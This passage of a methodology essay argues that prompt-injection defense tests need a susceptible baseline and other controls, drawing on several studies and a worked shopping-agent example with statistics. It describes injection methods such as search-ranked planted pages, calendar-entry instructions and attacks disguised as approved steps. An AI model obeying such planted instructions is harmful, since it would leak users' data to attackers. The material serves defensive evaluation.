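If the procedure works on 90% of risky models and 10% of safe ones, a single failure multiplies the odds that the tested model is safe by 9, but if the rates are 90% and 85%, by only 1.5. To find $q_1$, the rate for risky models, testers must run the procedure on a model known to be capable of the harm. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the rate, and that "without it a null result cannot be weighed at all".

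That goes further than Kaur's results. Under Kaur's table of permitted claims, a tester with any number of independent trials can state an upper bound on the harm rate without a positive control. For example, zero harmful answers to 520 prompts gives a bound of 0.57%. The tester needs a positive control to go on to infer that the model itself is safe.

A strict rule would also discard useful work. *SearchInject* (Zhou, Jing and colleagues, 2026) studied language models that answer questions from search results. An attacker plants an instruction in a page and fills the page with search terms so that it ranks highly. The paper's defense scores each page for signs of this and withholds suspicious ones. With one common ranking method, the planted page reached the model's input in 94% of 1,200 cases without the defense and 16% with it.

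The team then gave 104 planted pages to two small models. The defense removed 83 of the pages, but neither model was confirmed to have followed a planted instruction even without the defense. Zhou and colleagues report this result and conclude that they cannot estimate any reduction in attack success. The study still supports the claim that the defense reduces exposure, and reporting the failed attacks does not weaken that claim, because baseline exposure was 94%.

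### What logs and direct requests can settle

Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, tested an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, in three of AgentDojo's simulated environments. In the office environment, no attack succeeded, even with no defense. A broken test could have produced the same result, so they investigated. In the run they describe, the agent opened a calendar with the planted instruction in one of its entries, then answered only the user's question. They also asked the agent directly to carry out the six attacker goals, and it could achieve three.

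These checks took little work and narrowed what the zero could mean. For the three goals that the agent could achieve, the zero is decent evidence that it ignores this attack wording during these tasks. It is not evidence of resistance for the other three, because the agent could not have achieved them no matter who asked. The checks also don't show whether a better attack would have worked or whether a defense would have helped. Narisetty and colleagues therefore judged the defense using the other two environments.

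An explicit refusal is better evidence than a log entry, because an agent that refuses a planted instruction has evidently received and understood it. Testers then need no baseline to show delivery. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) describes 14,560 runs of an agent system under attack, 68.4% of which ended in an explicit refusal. In another 21.6%, the planted content reached the model but the logs did not establish even a partial success. The model may have ignored the content, or tried to obey and failed.

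Logs are useful only if somebody reads them. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) describes a test in which a small model followed almost no planted instructions in one condition. In that condition, the model also produced plain-text summaries or echoed markup where the test expected structured output. Nobody had investigated why, and the paper warns that the near-zero rate "should not be read as robustness".

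A team that claims only that its agent resisted this attack in this setting can use logs, direct requests and a check of the scorer instead of a susceptible baseline. These checks can't show how strong the attack was, because a weak attack would produce the same results.

### Crediting the defense

Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, a defense that checks each of the agent's tool calls against a set of rules and blocks any that the rules don't allow. A language model writes the rules and updates them as the agent works. The table shows attack success rates averaged over three runs.

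| Environment | No defense, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Workplace chat | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In banking and workplace chat, the standard attack succeeded against the undefended agent often enough to show that Progent helped against it. Some of the drop in attack success in chat may have come from the agent becoming less capable, since the share of user tasks it completed there also fell, from 47.5% to 20.8%. The office results are the same in every column, and would have been even if the defense did nothing.

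The adaptive attack disguised the attacker's request as a harmless, approved step, to persuade the model that writes Progent's rules to allow it. On average it did worse than the standard attack. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that the milder wording may also have been less persuasive to the agent, and they acknowledge that the low success rate may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defense. They could have told these apart by running the adaptive attack on the undefended agent, since a baseline result for one attack doesn't carry over to another, but this was not one of their three conditions. The low success rates against the defended agent would be impressive if the same attack had succeeded half the time without the defense, but would mean little if it had succeeded only 5% of the time.

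Claims about other settings need much more than a baseline. Kaur points out that an observed harm rate of zero on one set of prompts puts no upper limit on the rate for a different set, unless there is some reason to expect similar results on both.

### Protection by design, proofs and past results

Sometimes the argument for a defense doesn't depend on failed attacks. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, an agent program that labels every piece of data by how far it can be trusted. It works in four steps:

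1. When a tool returns data from an untrusted source, the program labels the data as untrusted.
2. If the model reads that data, everything in its working text takes on the lower label.
3. Before any consequential action, such as sending an email to an outside address, a fixed program checks the label and blocks the action if it depends on untrusted text.
4. To keep the agent useful, the program can store untrusted results out of the main model's sight. A second model, which has no tools, can extract an answer from them in a restricted format.

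Even if a planted paragraph completely persuaded the model, the email would still not go out. If the program works as designed, the company can argue that this attack will fail without testing it on a susceptible model.

The program may have bugs, though, and an easy way to test for them is to run attacks with its policy checks on and off. FIDES stopped every injection in AgentDojo with the checks on, but when Costa and colleagues turned them off, attacks got through every agent design they tested, including FIDES. The checks, rather than the model, were therefore responsible for stopping the injections.

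The best baseline for such a defense is a model that always obeys the attacker, which a short script can imitate. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* includes a case where the model is fully compromised. In that case, a warning added to the model's prompt fails every time, while the attacker succeeds 23.1% of the time against one design with an outside monitor.

If a channel is closed by design, testers should report it as closed and not count attacks through it as attacks the system resisted. *BioFirewall* (2026), which presents a screen for AI-assisted genome design, tested 16 injections by writing each one into two fields at once. The screen discards one of those fields before it reads anything, so only the copies in the other field tested it.

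An argument from design also applies only to what the rules cover. Narisetty and colleagues list several gaps in defenses of this type. A user may paste in an attacker's text, which the agent then treats as trusted. Rules about actions don't prevent a planted paragraph from producing a misleading summary. Some tasks require the agent to act on untrusted text, such as adding a meeting from an email to a calendar. Designs often handle such tasks by asking the user for approval, but an attacker can try to fool the user. To test any of these gaps, a team still needs ordinary attacks and controls.

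Mathematical proof is a stronger but narrower exception. For some image classifiers, researchers can prove that no change to a given image within a stated limit will alter the classifier's answer. If the proof is valid, failed attacks within that limit add almost no further evidence, with or without a baseline. A successful one would expose a mistake in the proof or the software. The proof doesn't cover larger changes, and this exception rarely helps with agents because an attacker who can write any text has no comparable limit.

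A team can also reuse a recent baseline result if the attack, pages, tools and scorer have not changed. Narisetty and colleagues ran their whole study three times, and the average success rate on the undefended agent, 25.8%, had a standard deviation of only 2.1 percentage points, so an unchanged setup can evidently give stable results over a short period. The team still has to show that the channel works as it did before, just as a non-inferiority trial needs evidence that the old drug still works as it did. It could do this by, perhaps, planting the harmless "teapot" request before each batch. The high-exposure exception in QT studies has no equivalent here, because an attack doesn't have a dose that the team could increase.

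### Cost, hazard, closed models and early results

A baseline takes time and money, but showing that a channel is open takes fairly few attempts. If an attack works on the baseline 30% of the time, 20 attempts have a better than 99.9% chance of producing at least one success. Some test platforms supply a baseline. *ACEA* (2026) describes a platform whose target model has presets that range from "hardened" to "vulnerable".

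Measuring a defense's effect takes far more prompts than putting an upper bound on a model's harm rate. Kaur calculates that a team needs about 3,679 prompts for each of two models to have an 80% chance of detecting that one has half the other's 1% harm rate. If 299 prompts produce no harmful answer, that is enough to rule out a 1% rate with 95% confidence. A team that can't run enough prompts for the comparison can still report the upper bound.

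A more serious worry is that somebody could steal or misuse a model built to obey attackers. For prompt injection, the added danger is usually small because the team can use invented customer data, a test email address and an old model that anyone can already download. The danger is greater for jailbreaks that ask for help with weapons, because a useful baseline has to be both knowledgeable and willing to help. Developers that already keep such models could run an outside team's attacks on them and return only the success rates, though the team would have to trust the developer's count. If no such model exists, it may be better to accept a weaker claim about robustness than to build one just for the test.

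Outside testers of a commercial model usually can't switch its safeguards off, so they can't tell how much of its resistance to attack comes from a filter and how much from the model itself. They can still report that no attack succeeded against the product, and they can run the same attack on another model to show that it can work. It would be reasonable to expect a developer that advertises its filter to supply results with and without it.

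A strict rule could also discourage people from publishing early null results. It is better to publish them and state what is missing. In *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM*, Panossian (2026) tested whether two language models write more similar programs when they receive a theory as labeled instructions instead of ordinary prose. One part of the study found no effect. Panossian ruled out two faults in the measurement but reported that "No positive control was registered and none was run", and that nobody therefore knows how small an effect the study could have detected. A red team can disclose a missing control in two sentences, and other teams can then avoid repeating the test or add the control.

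### Eight requirements for a baseline

Red-teaming has no agreed standard for a susceptible baseline, but most of what one would need has a precedent elsewhere.

| Requirement | In the test of the shopping agent | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Same delivery path | Both agents use the same pages, page reader, tools and scorer | QT studies and mosquito tests |
| Feasible goal | Both agents can email the order history when the user asks | Agent benchmarks |
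| Margin fixed in advance | The baseline gives way by a stated amount, close to the rate the team wants to rule out | QT studies, though the team has to choose the figure |
| Similar skill | The baseline completes about as many ordinary tasks as the defended agent | New proposal |
| Negative control | Both agents also run on clean pages | Laboratory science |
| Known scorer | The team measures how many thefts the scorer misses | Safety software and measurement theory |
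| Equal effort | Each agent faces the same number of attempts and rewrites | Measurement theory |
| Enough cases | The team counts pages if its claim is about pages | Statistics |

Requiring all eight together is also a new proposal, meant for claims about what a defense did. A team that only wants to show the channel is open needs the same delivery path, a negative control and a few verified successes.

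**Feasible goal.** *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a model's propensity to do something from its capability to do it. The paper is about research on scheming, but the distinction also applies to red-teaming. A direct request tests only capability.

A team that wants to rule out a success rate above 5% could require in advance that the lower confidence bound on the baseline's rate be above 5%. A baseline with 18 thefts in 200 attempts would meet this requirement. As with the control drug in a QT study, the best baseline meets the requirement without exceeding it by much.

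**Negative control.** In one group of paper-reviewing tests in *LongPIBench* (2026), a model met the attacker's goal 3% of the time with no attack and every time under each of six kinds of attack. An attack with a 3% success rate in those tests would therefore have had no effect. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) accounts for this by running each model on clean documents and subtracting the rate measured there. Summerfield and colleagues describe what can happen without such comparisons. Researchers in the 1970s believed they had taught chimpanzees to use language, until one of them studied the recordings and found that the trainers had unintentionally prompted the signs.

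A team can test its scorer without running any new attacks. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) keeps 2,080 model responses fixed, changes only how judges score them, and compares the scores with human labels on half of the responses. In the DeepSeek Harness assessment, two judges scored the same runs and counted similar numbers of full successes (819 and 772) but very different numbers of partial ones (298 and 1,060). The choice of judge would therefore have little effect on a claim about completed attacks but a large effect on a claim about any influence on the agent.

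Comparing a defended agent with an undefended one is fair only if the team attacks both with equal effort. Chouldechova and colleagues note that a new treatment isn't shown to be better if more patients survive two years on it than survive three years on the old one. A team makes a similar mistake if it rewrites its attack for 15 rounds on the undefended agent and then tries only the final version on the defended one. Rewriting also changes what counts as a trial. Kaur argues that an expert who sends 100 prompts, each based on the reply to the last, has run one trial, not 100.

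**Enough cases.** Kaur uses a standard correction for attempts that tend to succeed or fail together, such as those on the same page:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Here $n$ is the number of attempts, $m$ is the number on each page and $\rho$ is the correlation between attempts on the same page. With 200 attempts, ten on each page and a correlation of 0.1, the effective number of attempts is about 105. The rule of three then gives a bound of roughly 2.8% instead of 1.5%. Kaur treats this as an approximation and recommends modeling the correlation directly for the final figure.

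It also matters whether a result counts prompts or single responses. Kaur notes that Anthropic's report on Claude 2 found harmful responses to 4 of 328 prompts, but the testers had sampled five responses to each prompt. The report therefore doesn't show how often a single response was harmful, which is what a user would want to know.

### When the control itself fails

A model can be labeled susceptible without being so. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gives an example from interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Researchers often label a feature of a model's internal activity with a concept because the two tend to appear together. The study tested whether such features matter for their concepts by removing each one and checking whether the model's predictions of the concept's word worsened more than its predictions of other words.

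As a positive control, the researchers also removed directions in the model's activity that they calculated should have mattered for the word. On one layer of the larger of two models, removing them had the wrong effect in 93% of cases because it harmed other predictions more, and the test detected only 7% of the directions. On another layer of that model, the effect was wrong in 19% of cases. On both layers of the smaller model, the effect was never wrong, and the test detected 90% of the directions.

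The 7% alone doesn't show that the test was insensitive, because if removing a direction doesn't have its intended effect, there may be nothing for the test to detect. The researchers relied on the control only where it had the wrong effect less than 10% of the time. They acknowledge as a weakness that they used the same score to decide whether the control was valid and whether the test had detected it. A red team should likewise confirm that its baseline is susceptible, using something other than the attack under test, such as plain harmful requests to a model whose refusals somebody has tried to remove.

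A team whose control fails should call the test inconclusive. The same paper describes an audit of software that labels the steps in a model's mathematical reasoning. The researchers used a model with 7 billion parameters because the original 27-billion-parameter model did not fit on their hardware. The smaller model could not identify the solutions they had built to contain a fresh start. They attributed this to using the smaller model and drew no conclusion about the software.

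A control can also pass and leave the main question unanswered. Zhang and Yao (2026), in *Not all generalisation failures can be bought back*, looked for a link between individual listeners' brain activity and their ratings of pieces of music. As a control, they tried to predict when in the session each piece was played from the brain recordings, which drift over time. This worked for 29 of 31 listeners, but they found no link with the ratings beyond chance.

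However, each listener had rated only about 30 pieces. In simulations, the test detected a moderately strong link (a correlation of 0.40) only 10% to 13% of the time, and detecting it reliably would take 314 ratings per person. The control had passed because drift was a much larger effect, with an average correlation of 0.57. Zhang and Yao therefore don't treat the null result as evidence that no link exists. In another set of recordings, from 94 people, nobody passed both of the controls chosen in advance, and Zhang and Yao withdrew the analysis.

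A red team could repeat the listeners' problem by pooling its results. If attacks on the baseline succeed in 60 of 200 attempts over 20 pages, the control passes for the test as a whole. But if the company then claims that each page is safe, it has only ten failed attacks per page, so the upper bound on the success rate for any one page is 26%.

### Four results and the claims they support

Suppose the shopping company has put a guard in front of its agent and wants to advertise it. The red team runs four tests with the same pages, tools and scorer, and confirms that clean pages produce no thefts.

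| Test | Thefts or emails sent | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Defended agent, planted paragraph | 0 of 200 | 0% |
| Same agent without the guard, planted paragraph | 4 of 200 | 2% |
| Same agent with refusal training removed and no guard, planted paragraph | 130 of 200 | 65% |
| Defended agent, user asks for the same email | 180 of 200 | 90% |

The channel is viable. The 130 thefts show that planted text can reach the model and change what it does, and that the scorer can detect the result. If the team has verified the four thefts without the guard, they show the same for the company's own model. The direct requests show that the defended agent can send the email, so lack of skill doesn't explain the absence of thefts. The team should still read the logs of the 20 direct requests that did not count. If the agent sent the email in all 20 and the scorer missed it, the scorer catches only 90% of emails,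 and the upper bound on thefts rises from about 1.5% to about 1.7%.

The results don't show that the guard helped. Attacks succeeded 0 of 200 times with the guard and 4 of 200 times without it, a difference with a p-value of about 0.12 on Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts. The data fit both a guard that does nothing and one that lowers the success rate by up to about 5 percentage points. This is a floor effect, because the model resisted 98% of the attacks on its own. The large drop in the table, from 65% to 2%, happened before the team added the guard. It probably reflects the model's refusal training, assuming that removing the training didn't also damage something else.

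If the channel is open and the attempts are independent, 200 failed attempts are about 57 times as likely with a fully robust agent as with one that gives way 2% of the time, but less than 3 times as likely as with one that gives way 0.5% of the time. Comparing the defended agent with the 65% baseline would produce an enormous ratio, but it would only be evidence against a level of weakness that nobody suspected.

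The company could use the following wording:

| Result | Permitted wording | Wording to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Defended agent, 0 of 200 | "None of 200 attempts with this attack succeeded. If the attempts were independent, the success rate in this test was probably below 1.5%." | "Our agent is immune to prompt injection." |
| Refusal training removed, 130 of 200 | "The same attack succeeded in 65% of attempts on a weakened version of the model, so the test could detect a theft." | "Our guard cut attacks from 65% to zero." |
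| No guard, 4 of 200 | "The model resisted 98% of attempts without the guard. We have not shown that the guard improves on this." | "The guard stopped every attack that got past the model." |
| Direct request, 180 of 200 | "The agent can carry out the attacker's task when a user asks for it." | "The agent refuses to send customer data." |

To credit the guard, the company could run more attempts, but it would need many. If the attack's true success rate is 2% without the guard and zero with it, about 400 attempts on each version would give an 80% chance of a statistically significant difference. A stronger attack would require fewer attempts. If a rewritten paragraph succeeded in 20 of 200 attempts without the guard and in none of 200 with it, the p-value would be about one in a million, and the company could say that its guard stops that attack.
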